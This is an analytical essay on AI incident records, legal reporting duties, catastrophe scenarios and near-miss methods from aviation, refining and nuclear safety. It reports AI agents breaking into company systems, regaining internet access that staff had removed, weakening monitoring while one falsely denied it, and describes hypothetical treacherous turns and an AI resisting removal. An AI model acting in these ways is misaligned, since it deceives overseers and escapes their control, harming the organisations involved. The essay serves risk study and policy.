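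A single editor's search can change the pattern of incidents in a database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 records added to the database from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. At least 15 of the new records concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Reports of faked videos around an election there had led Atherton, an editor of the database, to search the local press for earlier cases. The search preserved events that the international press had missed, but the number of records does not mean that Kosovo has an unusual amount of AI misuse.

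News coverage also favours harm that people can see. Programs that generate video, voices or images account for about half of the reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. A fake video of a politician is made to be widely seen, but a journalist without the hospital's records would have had little chance of finding any of the sepsis cases that Epic's model missed at Michigan.

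Companies know about some failures that nobody else can see. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked. Other developers found similar break-ins only when they searched their records after the attack on Hugging Face.

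Aviation has the same difficulty with voluntary reports. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says these reports cannot show how often such events happen or establish a stable trend. The reports are still useful because one account of a confusing runway sign may be enough to get the sign changed. Aviation accident rates come from compulsory accident reports and records of hours flown.

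AI records can be useful in the same way. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether agents resist hidden malicious instructions. Every test involves an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures without one. A developer who relied on those tests alone would miss a kind of failure that has already happened, however rare or common it is.

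Mengesha and colleagues estimate changes in harm and in use separately. If harm has grown faster than use, the risk per use has risen. They advise giving no answer when the plausible range for either change covers more than a factor of 100 and experts can't narrow it. Comparing two years removes a reporting bias only if the bias stays about the same, and a deliberate search like Atherton's can change it within months.

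### Ten years of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a rare case where news-based records can be checked against compulsory ones. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to report the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied methods for tracking epidemics to 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated from July 2014 to February 2025.

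The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late news reports raised the correlation only to 0.20. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the compulsory record then fell almost to zero, but incidents in the news-based record increased because the press was covering the story.

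The researchers also asked whether incidents were becoming more serious. They gave each one a weight according to its severity rating:

| Rating | Weight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 |

Negligible and minor incidents made up 96 per cent of the total. The monthly number of incidents showed no clear trend, but the weighted score rose slightly. Chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence for an increase is weak.

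The ratings weaken the evidence further because they measure impact on national security, not physical harm. So none of the fatal crashes counts as severe, including those involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. Of the three incidents rated substantial, only the Cruise accident was a crash of a driverless car. The other two were a case involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

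The weighted score for all 75 incidents is 180. Rating the Tesla and Uber deaths as severe would add about 95 points, all in the first half of the period, which would weaken the upward trend and might reverse it.

For the four years with mileage data, the researchers calculated a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to fall over time, but the fall could easily be due to chance. The calculation also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. Still, the data support the idea that a steady or rising number of incidents need not mean the cars are becoming more dangerous when they are also driving much more.

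Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from such records than a formula can show. They read the reports and identified when Waymo and Cruise began driving in California and when Cruise stopped. Reading reports this way is useful for finding changes in exposure, but their example is a limited test of expert judgement because they made the judgement themselves and also had the compulsory data.

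### 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 public reports of AI incidents that harmed someone under 18 or could plausibly have done so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers coded each incident for one harm to the individual, one harm to society and one main failure.

Harm to a child's dignity or identity was the most common kind, with 475 incidents, followed by psychological harm with 409 and loss of autonomy with 135. Sexualised depictions alone accounted for 316. In one case, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. Age checks could not have protected the girls from an adult user of the app, because the girls had never used it themselves.

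| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's technical behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but can't by itself anticipate most of the documented harm. This is plausible, but it depends on how they assigned causes. They count the Baltimore alarm as a technical failure, although they attribute its severity to the school's procedure. The first group also includes 146 cases of products that encouraged users to rely on them too much or treat them as human, which a developer might have found by testing the model in long conversations. Without those cases, the group would still be the largest, but it would fall from a majority to 48 per cent.

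Two researchers coded the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. In a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for failures. Scores between 0.67 and 0.80 conventionally support only tentative conclusions, and the researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional.

The study can't show which harms are most common among children. A fake nude that circulates at a school may lead to a police report and a news story, while a child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never appear in either. The researchers also didn't record whether the systems had passed safety tests, so the data don't support the title's description of them as "safe by benchmark". The study does show that some harm reaches children who never use the system, since a few well-documented cases are enough to establish this.

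### Finding the cause of one incident

To explain an incident, investigators first reconstruct the order of events. They compare the system's inputs with what it did, and what people knew with what they decided. Then they ask which changes would have prevented the harm. For the school alarm, they would want the camera image, the system's confidence score and the threshold for an alert. They would also need to know who saw the alert, what that person told the police, and how many earlier false alarms the school had had. News reports seldom contain more than a few of these facts.

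Sidhu and colleagues describe two kinds of evidence that investigators need. Technical logs record what users asked, what an agent did and how its permissions changed. Organisational records show who approved the system, which safeguards existed and what the company altered after release. The evidence may be spread among a model's developer, a cloud provider and the business that built the product. Some agents' memory systems also don't keep a record that investigators can trace.

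An engineer's account in the AI Incident Database contains details that an outsider would be unlikely to find. The engineer had let a coding agent, Claude Code, manage a website's servers. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, the engineer put the site on the same private network as other projects, which made changes riskier. The engineer also let the agent run a plan without first checking it by hand, and noticed a problem only when the agent began creating duplicates of existing servers and other resources. An investigator with only the agent's log might blame the agent and miss both of the engineer's decisions. But people who describe their own mistakes may leave things out, so investigators need the log too.

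Keeping better records has drawbacks. Logs of conversations can expose private information even after a company removes names, and staff have to examine large numbers of automatic alerts. Automatic monitoring also isn't enough on its own. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

### Legal duties to report

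California, New York and the European Union have made some reports compulsory. Their laws differ in whom they cover and how quickly companies must act:

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
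| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |

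As of December 2026, SB 53 and the EU's Article 55 are in force. The RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. The EU scheduled Article 73 for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so it is uncertain how far Article 73 now binds companies.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of these events:

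- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

The RAISE Act uses the same definition. According to Fischer and Presta, no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it yet. The attack on Hugging Face involved a loss of control but no known death or injury. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring come closer to the fourth event, since one of them falsely denied doing so, but someone would still have to show that their actions materially increased catastrophic risk.

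OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It isn't clear that the company had to report it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

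Even a complete set of reports may not reach researchers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's reports go to different authorities with no duty to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure.

### How wide the duty should be

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law covers the wrong systems. The law identifies frontier models by the computing power and money spent on training, but a smaller model can do serious damage if someone gives it tools and lets it act alone. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that openly available models could run a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices.

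Open models create another gap, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what happens. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to extend to companies that build products on models or deploy them. They would judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and setting.

There are good reasons to keep the reporting duty narrow. The largest developers have the most capable models and the staff to investigate failures, while a small clinic may not have the logs. A broad duty could also make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones. If hospitals had to report every false sepsis alert, Michigan Medicine alone would have filed 6,128 reports in under a year.

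California's rule for self-driving cars suggests a way to limit the reporting burden without exempting smaller models. It requires companies to report collisions, which are easy to recognise, and mileage, so regulators can calculate a collision rate. A similar rule for AI agents might require operators to report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers, whatever the size of the model, and require large operators to report how many hours their agents run. Break-ins that the operator never notices would still go unreported.

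Companies also have little reason to report near misses if doing so exposes them to a lawsuit. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting companies that report them from some liability. Similarly, the American aviation regulator already waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, but not for accidents or crimes.

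## How could a deployed AI system cause a global catastrophe?

No AI incident on record comes close to a global catastrophe, so researchers who want to know how one might happen write scenarios. Each scenario is a chain of steps, and its probability is

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

where each $p$ is the chance of a step once all the earlier ones have happened. Five steps with an even chance each give about 3 per cent, so a detailed scenario can be convincing to read and still improbable. But steps often share a cause. A company that skips one precaution to keep up with its rivals will probably skip the next one too. If the first step has an even chance and each of the other four then follows nine times in ten, the whole chain has a 33 per cent chance.

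*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the routes to catastrophe by cause. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm. In misalignment, an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Systemic risks come from the combined effect of many systems on society, even if each one works as intended. Misuse requires someone who wants to do great harm, but misalignment and systemic risks could begin with an ordinary deployment.

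### Context, affordances and permissions

Experts disagree on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, and on how strong those abilities would have to be. In a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) therefore look at three things an operator can decide without settling either question.

The deployment context is what the system does and where it does it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army and an AI that selects the army's targets both work in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. What a system can do also depends on its affordances, such as an internet connection, and its permissions to use them. To post on a social media site, for example, a system needs both a connection to the site and permission to post. Without that permission, it may still be able to read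 the site.

Stix and colleagues advise operators to give a system only the affordances its task requires, list everything each one makes possible, and use permissions to restrict what the task doesn't need. For example, an email account lets an assistant arrange meetings, but it also lets the assistant write to anyone. The operator could permit it to write only to colleagues.

Limiting a system's affordances works only for affordances that somebody has noticed. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service meant for installing software. Tight limits also make a system less useful, so operators will be tempted to relax them. Stix and colleagues expect that more advanced systems may persuade people to do so.

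### Degrees of loss of control

The same report tries to pin down what writers mean by loss of control. Its authors went through 130 works on AI risk and found 40 relevant scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then distinguished three degrees:

| Degree | What happens | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | 0 |
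| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at high cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction | 4 |

One taxonomy separates deviation from bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Under this taxonomy, a coding agent that deletes a company's database against instructions is a deviation, which doesn't count as loss of control. An AI that escalates a conflict until two countries bomb each other would be a bounded loss of control.

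The scheme is supposed to combine how severe an event is with how hard it is to stop, but Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both. A disaster that ended within an hour would therefore look as persistent as an equally costly one that lasted a year. Judging events by their damage also makes near misses look minor. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a deviation, although OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet after staff had removed their access. The report does acknowledge that some deviations may be warnings of worse to come.

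### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues go on to argue that society will probably drift into danger. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will keep becoming more capable.
2. Companies and governments will gain by using them in high-stakes settings with broad affordances and permissions, and competition will push others to follow.
3. Some system will then have, or be able to obtain, enough ability and access to cause loss of control if something sets it off. This is the "state of vulnerability".
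4. Misalignment or a plain malfunction will eventually set it off.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how misalignment can arise. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old place, because it had learned to pursue that location. An AI can also malfunction without having a mistaken goal. For example, two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, reacted bizarrely to certain rare strings of characters. When asked what one such string meant, a model explained the word "distribute" instead.

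There is strong evidence that AI agents are becoming more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, they judged that agents could not yet work independently for long enough to cause a loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents worked on some tasks for days and took part in an attack on another company. This was far from a takeover, but it shows how quickly such judgements go out of date.

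Competitive pressure also encourages deployment, but it does not always lead to it. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways even though they had a better crash record on city streets than human drivers. However, even if most governments and companies refused to deploy a powerful system, one careless organisation that deployed one could still create a state of vulnerability.

Stix and colleagues define the state of vulnerability as one in which a trigger is enough to cause loss of control, so the link between that state and disaster is partly a matter of definition. It is still an open question whether society will reach such a state, and whether safeguards could stop a trigger from causing loss of control. Stix and colleagues think safeguards might hold off the danger, though with difficulty.

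The claim that a disastrous trigger will "eventually" come holds only if people fail to keep reducing the risk. If the chance of a trigger is the same every year, the chance of at least one approaches certainty over time. At 1 per cent a year, it reaches 63 per cent after a century. But if the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent.

Stix and colleagues reply, in effect, that the risk can't fall steadily because each new model, task or permission changes it, which makes every deployment "a roll of the dice". Their argument is plausible while the technology changes every few months. They are also right that nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance. But most malfunctions make a system worse at its work, and a malfunctioning system will generally also be bad at resisting people who try to stop it. A malfunction could plausibly cause a regional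 blackout, though it is much harder to see how one could lead to extinction without misalignment.

They give no probability for any of this. They recommend acting as if loss of control will happen, because nobody can prove that a system will never fail. That is a reasonable rule for deciding how much access to give an AI system, but it isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

### A cascade through infrastructure

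In one scenario that Stix and colleagues collected, an AI locks human administrators out of critical computer systems, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, looks for historical events that resemble parts of such scenarios. One is Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Humans designed Stuxnet for that purpose, so it shows only that software can wreck industrial equipment. The full chain has better evidence at its start than at its end:

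| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Operators hand essential functions to automated systems | Observed in financial markets; conjecture for AI with wide control of a power grid |
| An AI system takes a harmful action | Observed on a small scale, as when coding agents deleted live data |
| The action does physical damage | Observed with Stuxnet, which people directed |
| The failure spreads faster than people can react | Observed in the share crash of May 2010, which involved rules written by people |
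| The AI stops operators from regaining control | Conjecture, though OpenAI's agents regained access that staff had removed |
| Essential services fail in many countries for a long time | Conjecture |

In the final step, a national disaster becomes a global one. A blackout does more damage the longer it lasts, but engineers can usually restart a grid, and a fault in one country needn't affect another. If 30 countries ran their grids with the same model, one fault could black them all out at once, as in other common-cause failures. Recovery would also take longer if the staff had forgotten how to run the grid by hand. Both conditions depend on decisions that utilities and governments have yet to make, such as whether to buy from one supplier and whether to keep practising manual control.

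### Nuclear and military decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI is therefore more likely to lead to nuclear war by advising leaders than by launching weapons itself. An AI system could interpret the enemy's movements or draft the options, a leader under pressure could act on its advice, and the other side could respond in kind.

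Armed forces already use AI to help identify targets, and people in experiments have followed wrong advice from AI about aircraft. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested what language models might advise in a crisis by having them act for invented countries in simulations. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

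Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that player knew it was an accident.

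No model ever gave in or withdrew. Under pressure, the models at most reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks happened, but rarely.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour a good deal. GPT-5.2 played twelve games against the other two models. It tended to be passive in the four games without a deadline, and lost them all. In the eight games with a deadline, it won six and was willing to launch a large nuclear strike to avoid defeat. The number of games is small, but the results suggest that a model's restraint in a test without time pressure is poor evidence of how it will act when time is running out.

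Jensen and colleagues used scenarios written by experts instead of a game, which gave them a much larger sample. Of the 151 scenarios, 76 were about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and how alarming the text was, then gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or it could recommend threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

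The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Google's Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of answers, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most when advising North Korea. The study's design can't show whether this reflects a bias or a sound reading of North Korea's position.

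The answers were also inconsistent. Across five runs of the same prompt, with only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed just 43 per cent of the time. If a model recommends a nuclear option in one answer out of ten, and the answers are independent, staff who ask it the same question five times have a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one such recommendation.

The percentages don't show how often an AI adviser would urge a nuclear threat in a real crisis. Each of Payne's games had a winner, which gives a player reason to fight on, and the models may well have recognised the situation as fictional. Real leaders have advisers, allies and families, and they can telephone the enemy. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice format isn't meant to reproduce how anyone uses or should use these models, and they had no correct answers to grade the models against.

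The objection is weaker against comparisons within a simulation. If a deadline or the order of the options can change a model's choice when little else does, an adviser built on that model could be unreliable in a real crisis too. Nobody has shown that a leader would follow such advice, or that the conflict would then become nuclear. Stix and colleagues don't think the possible benefits could ever justify giving an AI direct control of nuclear weapons.

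### A flawed system that builds its successors

Stix and colleagues call AI research high-stakes because it produces the next AI system, even though it looks less dangerous than a missile base because a mistake usually wastes only time and computing power. A fault in today's model could affect every later one.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A company uses its own models for research, with broad permissions | Observed |
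| A model has a fault that the company's tests miss | Observed, for example in GPT-4o |
| The model passes the fault on through the code, training data or grades it produces | Plausible; models do overrate answers that contain their own mistakes |
| Research speeds up until people can no longer check it | Conjecture |
| A much more capable successor pursues unintended goals and people can't stop it | Conjecture |

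Some researchers fear that the speed-up would be hyperbolic, which means that each doubling of ability would come faster than the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. All the doublings together, however many there are, would then take less than

$$12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 24 \text{ months}$$

No real process could keep accelerating like this forever, but the first six doublings, a 64-fold increase, would take less than two years, and the sixth would take about 11 days. People who need a month to test a new model would fall behind after the fourth doubling. If each doubling took 12 months instead, the same increase would take six years. A shortage of computing power could keep growth closer to that slower pace, because experiments take time to run however clever the system that designs them.

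Companies do watch for part of this. In 2025, Stix and colleagues quoted thresholds from two companies' safety policies. Anthropic's is met if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Google DeepMind's if AI has already made progress substantially faster. Both thresholds concern speed, so whether a company has crossed them doesn't show whether its models are passing on a fault.

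The last step of the chain relies most on theory, and Chin traces it to two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to seek resources and power. Together they suggest that a superintelligent system might try to take control whatever its developers intended. But Chin notes that people who make this argument rarely describe the physical steps to catastrophe, and Chin takes the steps for one example from a work of fiction.

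The historical comparison is the Chilean coup of 1973. Six months after President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44 per cent, the army overthrew the government and then ruled for 17 years. The coup shows that an established government can suddenly lose power to a force within the state, and that this can be hard to reverse. But the Chilean army already had soldiers and weapons, whereas an AI system would first have to get help from people or control of machines, so its affordances and permissions again matter.

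### Sudden or accumulated harm

All these scenarios depend on one dramatic failure. The philosopher Toby Ord holds that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and also describes an accumulative view, in which AI causes many kinds of smaller harm that people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy. These harms gradually weaken institutions until they break under a shock that a healthier society would have survived.

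The accumulative route requires damage from AI to outpace repair for a long time. As a toy example, suppose that a society can absorb a shock of size 100, and that each year AI-related harms reduce that capacity by 3 while repairs restore 2. After 40 years the capacity is down to 60, and any shock larger than that will overwhelm the society. If repairs restored 3 a year, the capacity would never fall.

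Chin describes one scenario in which AI takes over so much work that most people can no longer earn a living and lose their say in how society runs. Preventing this by limiting capable AI would be hard because people want it for good reasons. The early evidence on jobs is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and total employment, while other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The later steps, in which most people lose their livelihoods and their say in society, are conjecture.

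Accumulating harm and a decisive catastrophe may have different warning signs. If harm is accumulating, shocks of the same size should do more damage as the years go by. A regulator could check for this by comparing how long hospitals take to recover from similar computer failures ten years apart. A decisive catastrophe might come with no such trend, and the warning signs would be in the AI system, such as a growing ability to evade its developer's tests.

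Researchers could also ask what would have prevented a near miss. The event looks decisive if removing one system would have been enough, but if any of several ordinary failures could have set it off, the weakness lay in the institutions. The accumulative view also predicts that different harms make one another worse. For example, people who have lost trust in the news would respond less well to a public health warning.

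Such evidence would be hard to gather because counts of AI incidents depend heavily on who is looking for them. The two routes can also combine, since a takeover or a war would be easier to start in a society whose institutions were already failing. Stable hospitals and trusted news would be evidence against the accumulative view, but they would not protect against a sudden failure in a nuclear crisis.

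### What experts expect

Experts disagree sharply about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would detect the danger in time. They trace the disagreement to three questions: how capable AI systems will become, whether they will tend to act against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. An expert could be pessimistic about two of these and still think a catastrophe unlikely because of the third.

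*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which experts quantified 24 AI risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Experts rated only the risks within their own field, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

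For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or some comparable harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, and misalignment for comparison. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

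| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5% or more |

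The order means little, because the intervals overlap and the top five differed by only 0.05 points in average severity on a five-point scale. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a weapon could count under either of the first two. When all the experts chose their three greatest worries, no risk appeared on more than 27 per cent of the lists.

The intervals in the table also show how precisely the study measured the average, but little about how far individuals disagreed. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. An average can hide this disagreement. If 90 experts put a risk at 1 per cent and ten put it at 45 per cent, the average is 5.4 per cent, though nobody gave that figure. A few high estimates may help explain why all 24 risks, even exposure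 to toxic content, still averaged at least 5 per cent with safeguards in place.

The figures also cannot be combined into an overall probability, because the study did not cover how much the risks overlap. Eighteen of the risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85 per cent or more, but if they were mostly different descriptions of the same few events, it might be little more than 20 per cent.

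The experts may also have been more worried than most of their colleagues, since many chose to take part in a survey about AI risk. Specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy. According to Saeri and colleagues, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent in earlier forecasting tournaments.

Much of that gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, which is also roughly Grey and Segerie's threshold. The Delphi panel's threshold of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. A wave of cyberattacks could cause that much damage without killing anyone or disrupting life in most of the world.

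## Do everyday failures tell us anything about catastrophic ones?

Small AI failures happen every day, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn from them about a catastrophe.

The case for using everyday failures to learn about catastrophic ones is that failures of every size have the same causes. On this view, a catastrophe is an ordinary failure that reached more people or got past more safeguards. Epic's first sepsis model learned to predict a poor substitute for the disease, and a far more powerful system could pursue a poor substitute for its developers' aims. A software check that shares a faulty sensor with the AI will miss the same errors whether it is used on one hospital ward or 30 national grids. The causes within organisations are also the same, since managers who let a test continue after a small warning will probably do so after a larger one. If this is right,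 we can learn about catastrophic failures from small ones, which do less harm.

The case against learning about catastrophes from everyday failures is that a catastrophe may require something those failures never involve. This could be a new ability, such as designing a pathogen, access to weapons or a whole country's infrastructure, or intent. An AI system with its own goals and enough understanding of its situation would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. Grey and Segerie call this a treacherous turn. The system's record of small failures would then contain no warning, and the faults it hid might remain after developers had fixed every fault they could see.

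Safety engineers in older industries have had much the same argument, with many more accidents to learn from.

### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still quote. He wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Managers often draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

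Many of them concluded that they could prevent deaths by preventing minor injuries. If the ratio were fixed, halving the bottom of the triangle would halve the top. But Heinrich's ratio applied to similar accidents, and a workplace has many kinds of accident. Falls on a level floor cause plenty of bruises and few deaths, while explosions are rare and kill many people at once. Later researchers also could not find the records Heinrich had used to calculate the ratio.

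Suppose that a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year from slips and cuts, and that one such accident in 1,000 kills someone. The refinery also has a 1-in-50 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 15 people. (The figures are invented.) The expected number of deaths a year is

$$100 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 15 = 0.4$$

Handrails and better gloves then halve the slips and cuts. Expected deaths fall only to 0.35, because three quarters of them came from the risk of an explosion. If the managers paid for the handrails by cutting maintenance, and the chance of an explosion doubled, expected deaths would rise to 0.65 even though the injury rate would be the lowest in the refinery's history.

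### Texas City

Something close to this happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tall distillation column. A gauge showed the liquid level falling while it was rising, and a high-level alarm failed. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and the vapour exploded. The blast injured about 180 people and killed 15, all of them in or near temporary office trailers close to the unit.

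The refinery had a good record on personal injuries. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling its process hazards (fires, explosions and toxic releases).

Small failures had given warning of the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that the column had held too much liquid during most start-ups. BP had not investigated these events. They were small failures of the same process that later killed 15 people, so they indicated a danger that the count of cuts and falls did not.

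An AI company can make BP's mistake. It might report that its product is safer because it has halved the number of invented facts in its chatbot's answers. That would be a real improvement, but it would tell the company nothing about a different hazard, whether its agents will leave a test environment.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

Nuclear regulators have a way to pick out the small failures that matter. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power and the operators worked out what was wrong, so the core was not damaged. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators misread the situation and part of the core melted.

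The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, shortly after that accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that would have led to core damage if certain other things had also gone wrong. The NRC's analysts match the failures that occurred to the accident sequences in a risk model of the plant. They then calculate the conditional core damage probability:

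$$\text{CCDP} = P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{the failures that occurred})$$

The analysts treat whatever failed as failed. They give each safeguard that worked its usual chance of failing, since it might have failed too.

A second measure covers equipment that was out of order for a time when nothing else happened. If $f_0$ is the usual yearly frequency of core damage, $f_1$ the frequency without the equipment, and $t$ the time in years, the increase in core damage probability is roughly

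$$\Delta\text{CDP} = (f_1 - f_0) \times t$$

Suppose a plant's backup generator is broken for 30 days, and without it the frequency of core damage rises from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10,000. Over those 30 days, the probability of core damage increases by about 7 in a million. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if either measure is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The broken generator would therefore be a precursor, even though no one would have noticed any harm.

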